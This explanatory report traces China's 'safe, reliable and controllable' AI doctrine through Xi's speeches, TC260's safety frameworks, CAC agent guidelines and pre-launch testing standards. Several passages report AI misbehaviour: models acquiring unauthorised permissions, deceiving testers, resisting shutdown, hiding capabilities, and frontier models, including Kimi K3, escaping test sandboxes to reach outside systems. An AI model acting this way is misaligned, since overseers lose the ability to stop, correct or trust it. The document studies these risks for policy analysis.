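# Safe, Reliable and Controllable AI as State Doctrine: Monitoring, Early Warning and the Cost to Innovation

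## What is the "safe, reliable and controllable" doctrine, and where did it come from?

"Safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) is the Chinese leadership's phrase for the condition that artificial intelligence must meet as the country develops it. Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, tied the phrase to specific measures on 25 April 2025, when he addressed the Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Party. In one sentence, he told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, usage rules and ethical standards for AI, to build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", and to ensure "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the sentence a day later. The English here comes from the translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP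 Central Committee Politburo* (2025) by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

Technology monitoring is the continuous observation of AI systems and their abilities, by developers, testers or the state, to catch faults, misuse or dangerous capabilities. An early warning is a notice, ahead of serious harm, that a risk has risen and someone should act. Emergency response covers the planned steps after an incident, which are grading, containing and reporting it, recovering, and reviewing what happened. In the Chinese sentence, only a comma and the verb 确保 ("ensure") connect these systems to the goal of safe, reliable and controllable AI. CSET translated the link as "and ensure", which leaves the relationship open. *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington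 think tank, uses "to ensure", which makes the systems the means to that goal. The official English version of a later speech by Xi uses "in order to" at the same point, so the CSIS reading is probably right.

The first word of the formula, 安全, means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. A model that gives wrong medical advice and a foreign hacker who steals its data are both problems of 安全. Official English texts have used both "safe" and "secure" for it, sometimes within months of each other, so a change in the English wording is weak evidence of a change in policy.

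### How a phrase in a readout becomes an instruction

Under Xi the Politburo has held a "collective study session" (集体学习) roughly every six weeks. Each one covers a single subject, with a lecture by an outside expert and a speech by Xi. The session lasts about two hours, but according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Party staff work with the lecturer long beforehand and may hold three dress rehearsals. A professor who spoke on historical materialism in 2013 reported more than three months of preparation. The sessions usually serve to settle and broadcast the leader's view, and new policy rarely starts there. At the time, the public gets a readout, which is a summary written by Xinhua. *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), from the translation project DigiChina, notes that the official English version is often thinner than the Chinese.

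A study session readout influences officials through the Party hierarchy, but it creates no offences or fines, so companies cannot violate it. The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted by DigiChina, said that study sessions are used, among other things, to send signals to lower officials and make policies easier to implement. A ministry that wants to regulate something can then cite the general secretary, as the industry ministry did in 2021 when it quoted a 2019 study session in its guidance on blockchain.

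Remarks like Xi's do not automatically lead to action. ChinaTalk wrote in spring 2025 that later policies "sometimes" cite them, and that a July 2024 Party plenum's call for an AI safety oversight system had yet to produce anything substantial. In *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, DigiChina's forum of specialists on the 2025 session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote that Xi's urging might not speed up the standards bodies, which already had detailed work plans. No ministry can openly contradict the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", and every ministry has a reason to do some work under its heading, but the phrase doesn't specify how much work or by when.

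The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of the internet, data and AI, has the most work to do under that heading. Companies register an algorithm or AI service with it, a step called filing, after a security assessment and before they offer the service to the public. The CAC is also a Party organ. CSIS explains, in the introduction to its translation of the CAC's *General Secretary Xi Jinping’s Introduction to Important Ideology* (2023), that the regulator's name is the public name for the office of a Party commission on cyberspace. A statement by the general secretary therefore comes from the CAC's own chain of command.

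TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, writes most of the country's AI safety standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports that a CAC bureau director, Gao Lin, spoke at TC260's standards week in November 2023 and proposed that the committee use the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic text from the previous month, as a guiding framework for its standards.

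The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology both promotes the AI industry and regulates parts of it. It tends to turn central policy wording into tasks with numerical targets, as in the three-year plan in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, tests AI models and drafts standards. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, issues public security warnings.

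The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, also has a growing role. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay calling for stronger risk monitoring and early warning, a supervision platform for AI safety, and regular guides for companies and government departments. *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a report in the Singapore daily Lianhe Zaobao, lists the six risks Chen named: threats to political security, cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign technological monopoly, shocks to social governance, and changes in warfare. AI escaping human control is not one of the six headings.

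### The wording from 2017 to 2026

The phrase is older than Xi's recorded use of it. The New Generation AI Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*), published in July 2017 by the State Council, China's cabinet, contains the words 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展, or "ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI." The three adjectives describe how the industry is to grow.

The same plan contains early forms of all three instruments. Its chapter on supervision orders a "safety monitoring and early-warning mechanism" (安全监测预警机制) for AI, and a slightly earlier passage asks for ways of handling sudden incidents in complex AI settings. The idea therefore goes back at least to 2017, although the set phrase was new in 2025 and several specialists treated it as new. Wagner and Zhou pointed to similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a national emergency plan revised in February 2025. In 2017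 the State Council named different worries, citing AI's effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

The 2017 plan also discusses monitoring and warning by AI, at greater length than monitoring of AI. The State Council wanted AI to predict and warn of threats to infrastructure and public order, run early-warning systems for food safety and natural disasters, and promptly grasp changes in "group cognition and psychology" (群体认知及心理变化). Surveillance of AI and surveillance by AI have been described in the same terms from the beginning, so a Chinese official who speaks of an AI early-warning system may mean either.

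Xi took up the formula at the Politburo's first study session on AI, on 31 October 2018. DigiChina translated it as "secure, reliable, and controllable", and its editors later confirmed that Xi repeated the same Chinese words in 2025. The formula no longer ended with the word "development", so AI itself now had to be controllable. Xi said the purpose was to "safeguard the interests of the people and national security". He called for better analysis and prevention of potential risks, research on legal, ethical and social issues, and laws, institutions and ethical principles to keep AI's development "healthy". He did not mention monitoring, early warning or emergency response.

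The next step came from the security side of the state. On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission, a Party body that coordinates security policy and advises the Politburo (Trivium China, *Feeling AInsecure*, 2023). The meeting called for better "security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence" (Xinhua, *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity*, 2023) and adopted a document on building a monitoring and early-warning system for national security risks in general. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *习近平主持召开二十届中央国家安全委员会第一次会议* (2023), includes the phrase "real-time monitoring, timely early warning" (实时监测、及时预警).

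The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" appears in neither readout. Taipei Times, citing Beijing Youth Daily, attributed it to the meeting, but the quoted words match Xi's 2018 sentence almost exactly and probably come from there. The 2023 meeting's contribution was to list AI beside political security among the things to guard, and to direct officials to build a warning system two years before Xi asked for one specific to AI.

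In October 2023, China presented the formula to other governments with a fourth term added. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) proposes making AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The addition suits an audience of developing countries, since the initiative also proposes that they have an equal right to develop and use AI. The four-part version became the international one and recurs in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), while Xi kept to the original three terms at home.

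The Initiative also asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下 in the Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

Much of the material for the April 2025 session therefore already existed, and Xi's contribution was to combine it in his own words. Specialists disagreed about how much this mattered. In the DigiChina forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" as Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, and expected regulation to follow soon. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. Xi had mentioned neither large language models nor agents (AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human direction), and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a computer-vision researcher of an older school.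 Wagner and Zhou thought Xi had amplified the existing line without redirecting it. They considered it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the closed discussion had touched on the risks of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Toner's observation is a strong one because a warning system needs specific risks to watch for, and Xi did not name them in 2025.

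He came closer on 17 July 2026, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which the German broadcaster DW noted he was attending for the first time. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. In Chinese policy, inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, and secondary (or derivative) risks come from its use in society. Xi listed the three instruments again, this time after laws and regulations, and their combined purpose was now to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Xinhua's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary published the same day, reports that he also said the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control (失控), which is when a system acts outside human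 direction and nobody can readily stop or correct it.

The words on human control repeat the Chinese text of the 2023 Initiative character for character. In 2023 they were part of a list of tasks for developers, but in 2026 they became the goal of the state's own systems. The audience for the three instruments had also changed. In 2025 they were an order to Chinese officials, while in Shanghai they were a proposal to the world, which Xi paired with a call to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. That call is a complaint about American technology controls, and it is in some tension with the commission meeting of 2023.

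Later in the speech Xi used the old formula for China's own conduct, with one change. In 2025 China had to "hasten to formulate and improve" its rules; by 2026 it was "continuously improving" them. The ministry's English version of the three words was "safe, secure and controllable", without "reliable". Two months later "reliable" was back when ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered questions about warnings from American AI researchers, as reported in Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). Guo also mentioned that version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework had come out the day before.

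### Development first, or beside security

None of these texts is mainly about safety. In 2017 the State Council aimed to make China's AI world-leading overall by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It wanted the country to lead in AI theory, hold the high ground in technology and be "safe and controllable in application" (应用上安全可控). In 2018 Xi described faster AI development as a "strategic handhold" in global competition. The sentence on risk comes near the end of a long readout, after smart cities and elder care.

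The 2025 readout gives Xi's remarks in six paragraphs, one of which concerns risk. Wagner and Zhou thought even one paragraph was unusual, since safety normally gets a sentence or two in documents of this rank. The second paragraph begins with a call to seize the initiative and 赢得优势 in AI, which CSET translated as "win superiority" and CSIS as "gain an advantage". 优势 is the everyday word for an advantage, so "superiority" makes Xi sound somewhat more belligerent than the Chinese does, though the competitive aim is clear either way.

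It is less clear what sort of competition Xi had in mind. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the call for home-grown chips and software as a response to American export controls and concluded that the contest for AI supremacy was under way. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Beijing expected to win by spreading AI through the economy and was not racing to build human-level machines. The text supports Loke's reading, since its headline includes "application-oriented" and it never mentions artificial general intelligence. Both saw the influence of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose releases had impressed the world a few months earlier. Its R1 model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters.

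The diplomatic texts give development and security equal weight, from the "equal emphasis" of the 2023 Initiative onward. In July 2026 Xi said China would keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, and let "this thousand-li horse" (千里马, a legendary steed that covers hundreds of miles in a day) run both fast and steadily. The Party's press quickly took up the image. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary in the Party's theoretical journal Qiushi, calls stability without speed stagnation and speed without stability recklessness. It argues that clear and stable rules make innovation less uncertain and give companies the confidence to invest. This claim about the economy can be tested, but the commentary offers no evidence for it.

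In September the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, explained the image in full in *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* (2026). Its writer, Gu Yekai, argues that a horse without reins may turn wild and escape its rider, so the regulator must be neither absent nor overbearing. Gu lists the reins that already exist: the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, the interim measures on generative AI, a policy paper on agents, and several sets of ethical guidelines. The list includes no general AI law. Gu also insists that AI has no consciousness and that harm depends on how and why people use it. This fits poorly with the image of a wild horse, because a tool that only does what its users want can be misused but cannot escape their control. Both Gu and the Qiushi writer treat speed and steadiness as always compatible, and neither explains which should take priority when a safety test would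 delay a launch.

The latest official elaboration focuses more on procedure. On 1 December 2026 People's Daily published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang, 2026), an essay by Zhang Hongshi, the Party secretary and president of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, a provincial research institute. Starting from Xi's Shanghai speech, Zhang applies its demands to every stage of a system's life, from research and testing through deployment and operation to retirement. Zhang argues that high-risk systems should get closer monitoring, audit trails and a human who can step in, while low-risk ones should get lighter treatment. Ministries, companies and industry bodies should hold regular risk consultations and rehearse emergencies, and safety should be designed into products rather than added afterwards.

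Zhang's title omits "reliable" and uses only "safe and controllable" (安全可控), the short form Xi used as a heading in Shanghai. "Reliable" does appear in the body of the essay, in a passage on making the technology itself more robust. Zhang lists hallucination (a model's confident invention of facts), data abuse and deepfakes among the inherent and application risks, and loss of control and malicious use among the derivative ones. The essay is the work of a provincial academic and has no binding force, but it reads as a guide to what the leadership's words may now cover. Zhang does not define a high-risk system or assign the monitoring to any agency.

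## What do officials mean by "controllable"?

The word 可控, "controllable", does not specify who controls what. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, made this point in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai. She noted that the word has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In Shanghai, Xi also spoke of AI itself getting out of control, which was new.

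The opposite term, 失控 ("loss of control"), is no more settled. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, found no established Chinese definition of it for AI. The paper derives one from ordinary usage, under which 失控 occurs when a machine stops running according to set rules or human wishes, or when people lose the ability to operate and manage it. This covers both a model that doesn't follow instructions and an operator who has lost the password.

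Official texts apply the idea of control to four different things: people's ability to direct an AI system and stop it, the Party-state's ability to govern what the system outputs to the public, China's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign chips and software, and the security of the networks and data around AI against attackers. Officials would collect quite different information to monitor each one.

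### What a regulator would have to watch

The most concrete official text on human control is a set of guidelines on AI agents that the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued in May 2026. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know what an agent decides on its own and keep the final say.

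To check this, a regulator needs records of what an agent did with its permissions. It also has to find out whether a stop command works in the middle of a task, and whether the system behaves the same way outside a test as inside one. The last is the hardest to check, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass the test.

Political control has the firmest legal basis. Yaqiu Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) quotes the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, the CAC's main regulation of chatbots since 2023. The measures require providers and users to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image or undermines national unity and social stability. Wang writes that developers in practice have to keep sensitive material out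 of the training data and filter the model's answers.

Here a regulator examines text: the training data, the questions the model refuses, its answers to the rest, and how those answers spread once people post them. An inspector can do much of this with a list of questions, so it is probably the easiest of the four to check.

The Chinese term for technological self-reliance is 自主可控, "autonomously controllable". TC260 states the worry behind it in item 2.1.4(c) of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), writing that "individual countries" (个别国家) use technological monopoly and export controls to cut the global AI supply chain, which puts the supply of chips, software, tools and services at risk. TC260 lists this among AI's inherent risks, which turns a trade dispute into a safety problem, since an American export ban is not a flaw in a model.

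OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary, picks out this item as the most notable in the document, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already contained almost the same sentence, also under inherent risks. A regulator could watch for a cut-off without examining any AI system, by counting chip stocks, tracing where software components come from, and following foreign governments' export rules.

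The remaining concern is security against attackers. TC260 warns in version 3.0 that flaws in chips and computing platforms may let attackers alter a model, steal its weights (the trained parameters) or hijack a training job. Attackers may also poison a model's training data, or the documents and memory an agent consults later. The regulator's job here resembles ordinary cybersecurity work. It looks for vulnerabilities, break-ins, stolen credentials and data leaving the country.

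The state's monitoring has gaps. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television in September 2026 that three areas still lacked regular professional testing. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) lists them as poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components, and the strength of a model's guardrails.

### Loss of control in three versions of the Framework

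TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Singer (2025) stress that version 2.0 is not binding. They think it was written mainly for domestic readers in ministries, standards bodies and companies. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a map of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force. The Framework's wording is therefore a fair guide to what later standards may cover.

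| | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent; application | Inherent; application; derivative | Inherent; application; derivative |
| Place of loss of control | Last item under "ethical risks" of application | Derivative risks, plus a new principle on preventing it | Principle 1.5, and items in more than one class |
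| Main worry | A future AI that gathers resources, copies itself and tries to seize control | The same, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Agents and models that already break rules, and AI that speeds up its own progress |

Version 1.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has an item headed "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It follows items on discrimination and changes to the social order, and describes an AI that becomes self-aware and attempts "to seize control from humans". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists three classes of risk in version 1.0, but TC260's English text has two. Version 2.0 added the derivative class, according to OhmyNews and the China Daily report *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025).

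Version 2.0 added the principle of trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Jiang quotes two scholars who explained it to Chinese readers. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology tied the leadership's formula directly to human control, saying that the principle was there to keep AI's evolution "safe, reliable and controllable" and to guard against runaway risks to human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang Yingchun's commentary appeared on the CAC's own website, so it was partly publicity for the document.

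The practical content was thinner than those descriptions suggest. Sheehan and Singer cite an appendix that calls for human control at critical stages of an AI system and leaves the final decision to people. For "extreme situations", the drafters suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control". A developer could follow that suggestion by adding a switch, but whether the switch would work against a system that tries to avoid it is an engineering problem that an appendix can't settle.

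Research bodies under the CAC produced Version 3.0 with companies and institutes, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Principle 1.5 has the same title as the year before, but its content has changed. TC260 now names agents whose behaviour goes out of control as a prominent risk. The principle then calls for a system of laws, technology monitoring, risk early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is always under human control. This repeats Xi's sentence in Shanghai two months earlier almost word for word, so the committee has written the leader's goal into its technical guidance.

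The classification rests on three descriptions of AI. Inherent risks are the defects AI has as an information technology. Application risks arise because AI, as a tool, is open to mistakes and abuse by its users. Derivative risks arise because AI, as a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, disturbs society, the environment and ethics, and "may even" (甚至可能) escape human control.

Escape from human control therefore remains in the most distant class of risk, but much of the problem now falls under nearer classes. Inherent risks now include models that behave unexpectedly, for example by acquiring permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers or refusing a user's instructions. TC260 refers to industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or hid what they could do. Application risks include a separate heading for agents, covering stolen identities, excessive permissions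 and hijacked goals.

This is an improvement for anyone who has to build a warning system, because a tester can check whether a model obeys a stop command, while nobody knows how to check for the "self-awareness" of the 2024 text. Helen Toner's complaint that Xi named no specific risks in his 2025 remarks applies much less to version 3.0. The preface also says that whether the speed and direction of AI that learns and improves by itself will exceed human foresight and control "needs attention and vigilance", but TC260 does not say there what anyone should measure.

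### The security minister's list

Minister Chen Yixin's essay came out one day before version 3.0, in a magazine that the CAC publishes. He lists six risks, starting with the risk to the Party's hold on power, and the details of each are more informative than the headings.

The first risk is a "systemic" effect on political security. *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰* (2026), a Hong Kong news report from etnet, summarises Chen's claim that hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours at low cost. Chen described this as a war over public opinion and cognition that directly threatens the political system and its ideology. On cyberattacks, Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that the search for software vulnerabilities was becoming industrial.

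The minister blamed leaks of secrets on Chinese users who feed sensitive material to foreign AI products, and on foreign intelligence agencies, which use AI to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The fourth risk is foreign monopoly, by which Chen meant entity lists (blacklists of companies), technology controls, control over industry standards and closed-source products. The fifth, the shock to social governance, covers opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. The last is the change in warfare, for which Chen cited the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

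Three of the four kinds of control are easy to find in this list. Political control comes first, network and data security second and third, and self-reliance fourth. Human control comes closest to appearing in the fifth item, where the problem is accountability for automated decisions. The list reads like the work of an intelligence service, and an American one might well produce a similar list with the countries swapped.

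The supervision platform that Chen proposed would track patterns and trends in potential risks so that officials could close loopholes in time. Neither etnet nor China Daily names an operator for the platform or mentions a rule requiring companies to connect to it. The data it collected would depend heavily on which of the six risks it served. It would scan social media and accounts to catch political rumours, but it would need logs from inside the developer's systems to detect an agent that exceeds its permissions. Chen also asked for research on computing chips and software, and for faster progress on specific AI laws.

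### How seriously do officials take loss of control?

A November 2025 report by CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, ranks AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The 58-page report scored loss of control over a self-aware general AI very high on severity but low on near-term likelihood and maturity, making it a "medium-low" priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were less severe but likely, and ranked higher, as medium.

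A familiar objection to this way of ranking is that a low probability this year is a weak reason to put off preparing for an irreversible harm, since preparation may take longer than the warning allows. CAICT partly conceded this by asking for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. In its defence, the institute ranked highest the risks it could already observe. The same report contains tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, in which people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The report had no comparable evidence on self-aware machines.

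By September 2026 the lead regulator was describing control failures as events that had already happened. At a press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, listed five security challenges, which Global Times, a Party newspaper, reported as inherent flaws, model control, agents, misuse and "technological hegemony". On model control, Wang said that frontier models had bypassed sandboxes (closed test environments) during safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. CNA quotes Wang as asking for particular vigilance about this.

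The two positions are closer than they look, because CAICT ranked the risk from a hypothetical machine with a will of its own, while Wang Lihong spoke of current models that break out of tests. Still, CAICT's argument relied on the risk being unlikely in the near term, and such escapes weaken it. Officials in Beijing also could not treat the problem as an American one. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the Reuters report.

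Outside specialists disagree about what the leadership believes. In the DigiChina forum in July, Arcesati doubted that Xi's words showed concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks could suggest such concern, since an inherent risk could be a fault in a model's design. But Arcesati cited an essay, published in the Party's main theory journal a day before the speech, in which human control seemed to mean preserving human judgment and power in general, which people could lose even by relying on perfectly obedient machines.

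Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw a "subtle but meaningful" change of posture. Lu based this partly on Xi giving risk and early warning a prominent place twice within days, when leaders used to mention safety at the bottom of a speech or in a catch-all phrase. Lu linked the timing to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, officials thought it enough to regulate applications, and the safety of the underlying models seemed a distant concern. Now that the models are near the frontier, the danger is more immediate, and a country that wants to lead on global rules has to engage with other countries' fears. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general models on which applications are built.

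Version 3.0 came out after both had written, and it answers some of Arcesati's doubt at the technical level. TC260 lists insufficient safety alignment during training as a reason why models fail to take in safety rules, and deception of testers is a central topic in international alignment research. A document supervised by the CAC therefore raises the same concern that Western researchers have. It does not show that the Politburo shares the concern, and Chen's essay of the same week suggests that at least one senior official ranks it below several others. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over how to frame and prioritise them. His account fits the evidence on the experts but is weaker evidence of what ministers think.

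Legal powers show official priorities better than speeches do. Late in 2025 Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was still arguing that the State Council should have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival. Zhou wanted strict triggers to prevent abuse, and acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether China needed a general AI law. China has since begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents, which Tse believes would be the first in the world, and a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that research on broader legislation was speeding up.

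### Where the meanings collide

Human control and political control often support each other. Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". The Party cannot keep a model to its political line if nobody can steer it, and some of the same tools, such as filters, logs and training on what to refuse, help with both kinds of control.

The May guidelines and the Interim Measures differ on which human is in charge. Under the guidelines, the user of an agent should have the final say. Under the Interim Measures, a provider must make sure that its model does not produce certain content, whatever the user asks. A model that declines to write about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square is therefore controllable from the regulator's point of view, even though it disobeys the user. In principle, this is no different from training a model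 to refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, which developers everywhere do. The dispute is over which content models should refuse to produce and who decides, and Chinese users have no say in either.

The word "reliable" raises a harder conflict. In version 1.0, TC260 counts it as a fault when a model "generates untruthful or unreasonable content, but presents it as if it were a fact". The committee meant accidental errors, but a confident, slanted answer also fits the description. Yaqiu Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, collects the test results on this problem. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, reported in 2025 that leading Chinese models refused questions, gave evasive answers or repeated official framings on Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi.

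Other tests found effects beyond Chinese politics. Three European assessments found distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, examined a Ugandan chatbot built by further training Alibaba's Qwen-3 model. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. The group also found that some foreign companies had tried to remove the bias from a DeepSeek model before offering it to customers, but did not always succeed.

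These findings are good evidence of political slant but weaker evidence about general reliability, because questions about Taiwan don't test a model's medical knowledge or its code. To measure a wider loss of reliability, a tester would have to give the same medical questions and programming tasks to two versions of one model, one with the political training and one without. The Ugandan chatbot's caution about the local government could also come from the Ugandan material used in its further training, or from a general tendency towards polite answers. Separating these explanations would require a non-Chinese model that had received the same further training.

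Wang Lihong has made the official objection, under the heading of technological hegemony, that some countries use their influence over public opinion to produce misleading test reports on large models and discredit the technology of others. Wang also argues that these countries use their advantage in training data to spread their own values. The second complaint has some force, since no training set is neutral and English-language material dominates many of them. But it doesn't excuse a model's refusal to discuss a documented event, because the developer created that gap on purpose.

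The first complaint sets self-reliance against human control. Officials are entitled to check the work of testers in a rival country, who have a motive to publicise failures, but a sandbox escape is a fact about the model no matter who finds it. For Kimi K3, the finding came from London. AI Safety in China reports CAICT's observation that foreign evaluations concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. If regulators in Beijing treat foreign tests as hostile, they lose information on the subject their own testers have covered least.

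## How does China monitor AI systems before and after release?

China relies mostly on companies to monitor their own AI systems. A company that wants to open a chatbot to the public tests the model, files with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), monitors its users after launch and reports what it finds. Officials check part of this work. Almost all of these duties begin when a company decides to serve the public.

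### Before launch

Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. That description fits almost any general chatbot. A company that only sells access through a programming interface also counts as a provider.

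Companies base the content of the assessment on a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which CSET has translated. It builds on a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended, so departing from it is not in itself an offence. But it was written to support filing, so companies that want to get through filing have little reason to invent their own tests. The drafting group included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, alongside CNCERT and a research institute of the police ministry, so the large developers probably already knew they could meet the thresholds.

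The standard lists 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongdoing such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including health and privacy. The last two are gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, which apply in fields like medicine and finance.

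The company first samples each source of its training data and must drop any source in which more than 5% of the material contains illegal or "unhealthy" content. It then filters what remains, samples it again, and tests the finished model.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items for each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable |
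| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the total | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, judged by people; the same again, judged by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

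The company writes the questions itself and must update them every month. The main bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks under core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other risks. That means at least 400 questions on core values and 140 on other people's rights. The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspicious keywords, which it updates weekly.

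A pass mark of 90% means that up to 100 of 1,000 answers may contain prohibited content. The questions are meant to provoke such answers, so the share in ordinary use should be much lower.

The last row of the table caps refusals of harmless questions. This matters because the easiest way to pass the other tests is to refuse anything doubtful. The body of the standard sets no numerical limit. It requires the model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. The 5% figure, like the 95% one, is in an appendix of reference methods. It allows 15 wrongful refusals in a sample of 300, which is small enough that a model that really refuses 7% of harmless questions would still pass about one time in ten.

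The must-answer bank also has to include at least 20 questions each on China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs. A chatbot therefore can't refuse every question about Chinese politics, and its answers must not harm the national image. The developer of a specialised model may leave topics outside its field, such as history for a medical chatbot, out of the must-answer bank, but then has to put questions on those topics in the must-refuse bank.

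NewsGuard found that leading Chinese models refuse or dodge questions about Tiananmen. These models could still pass in full, because the company decides which question bank a question belongs in. The cap on refusals covers only the questions that the company has classed as harmless, and an outside user might class them differently.

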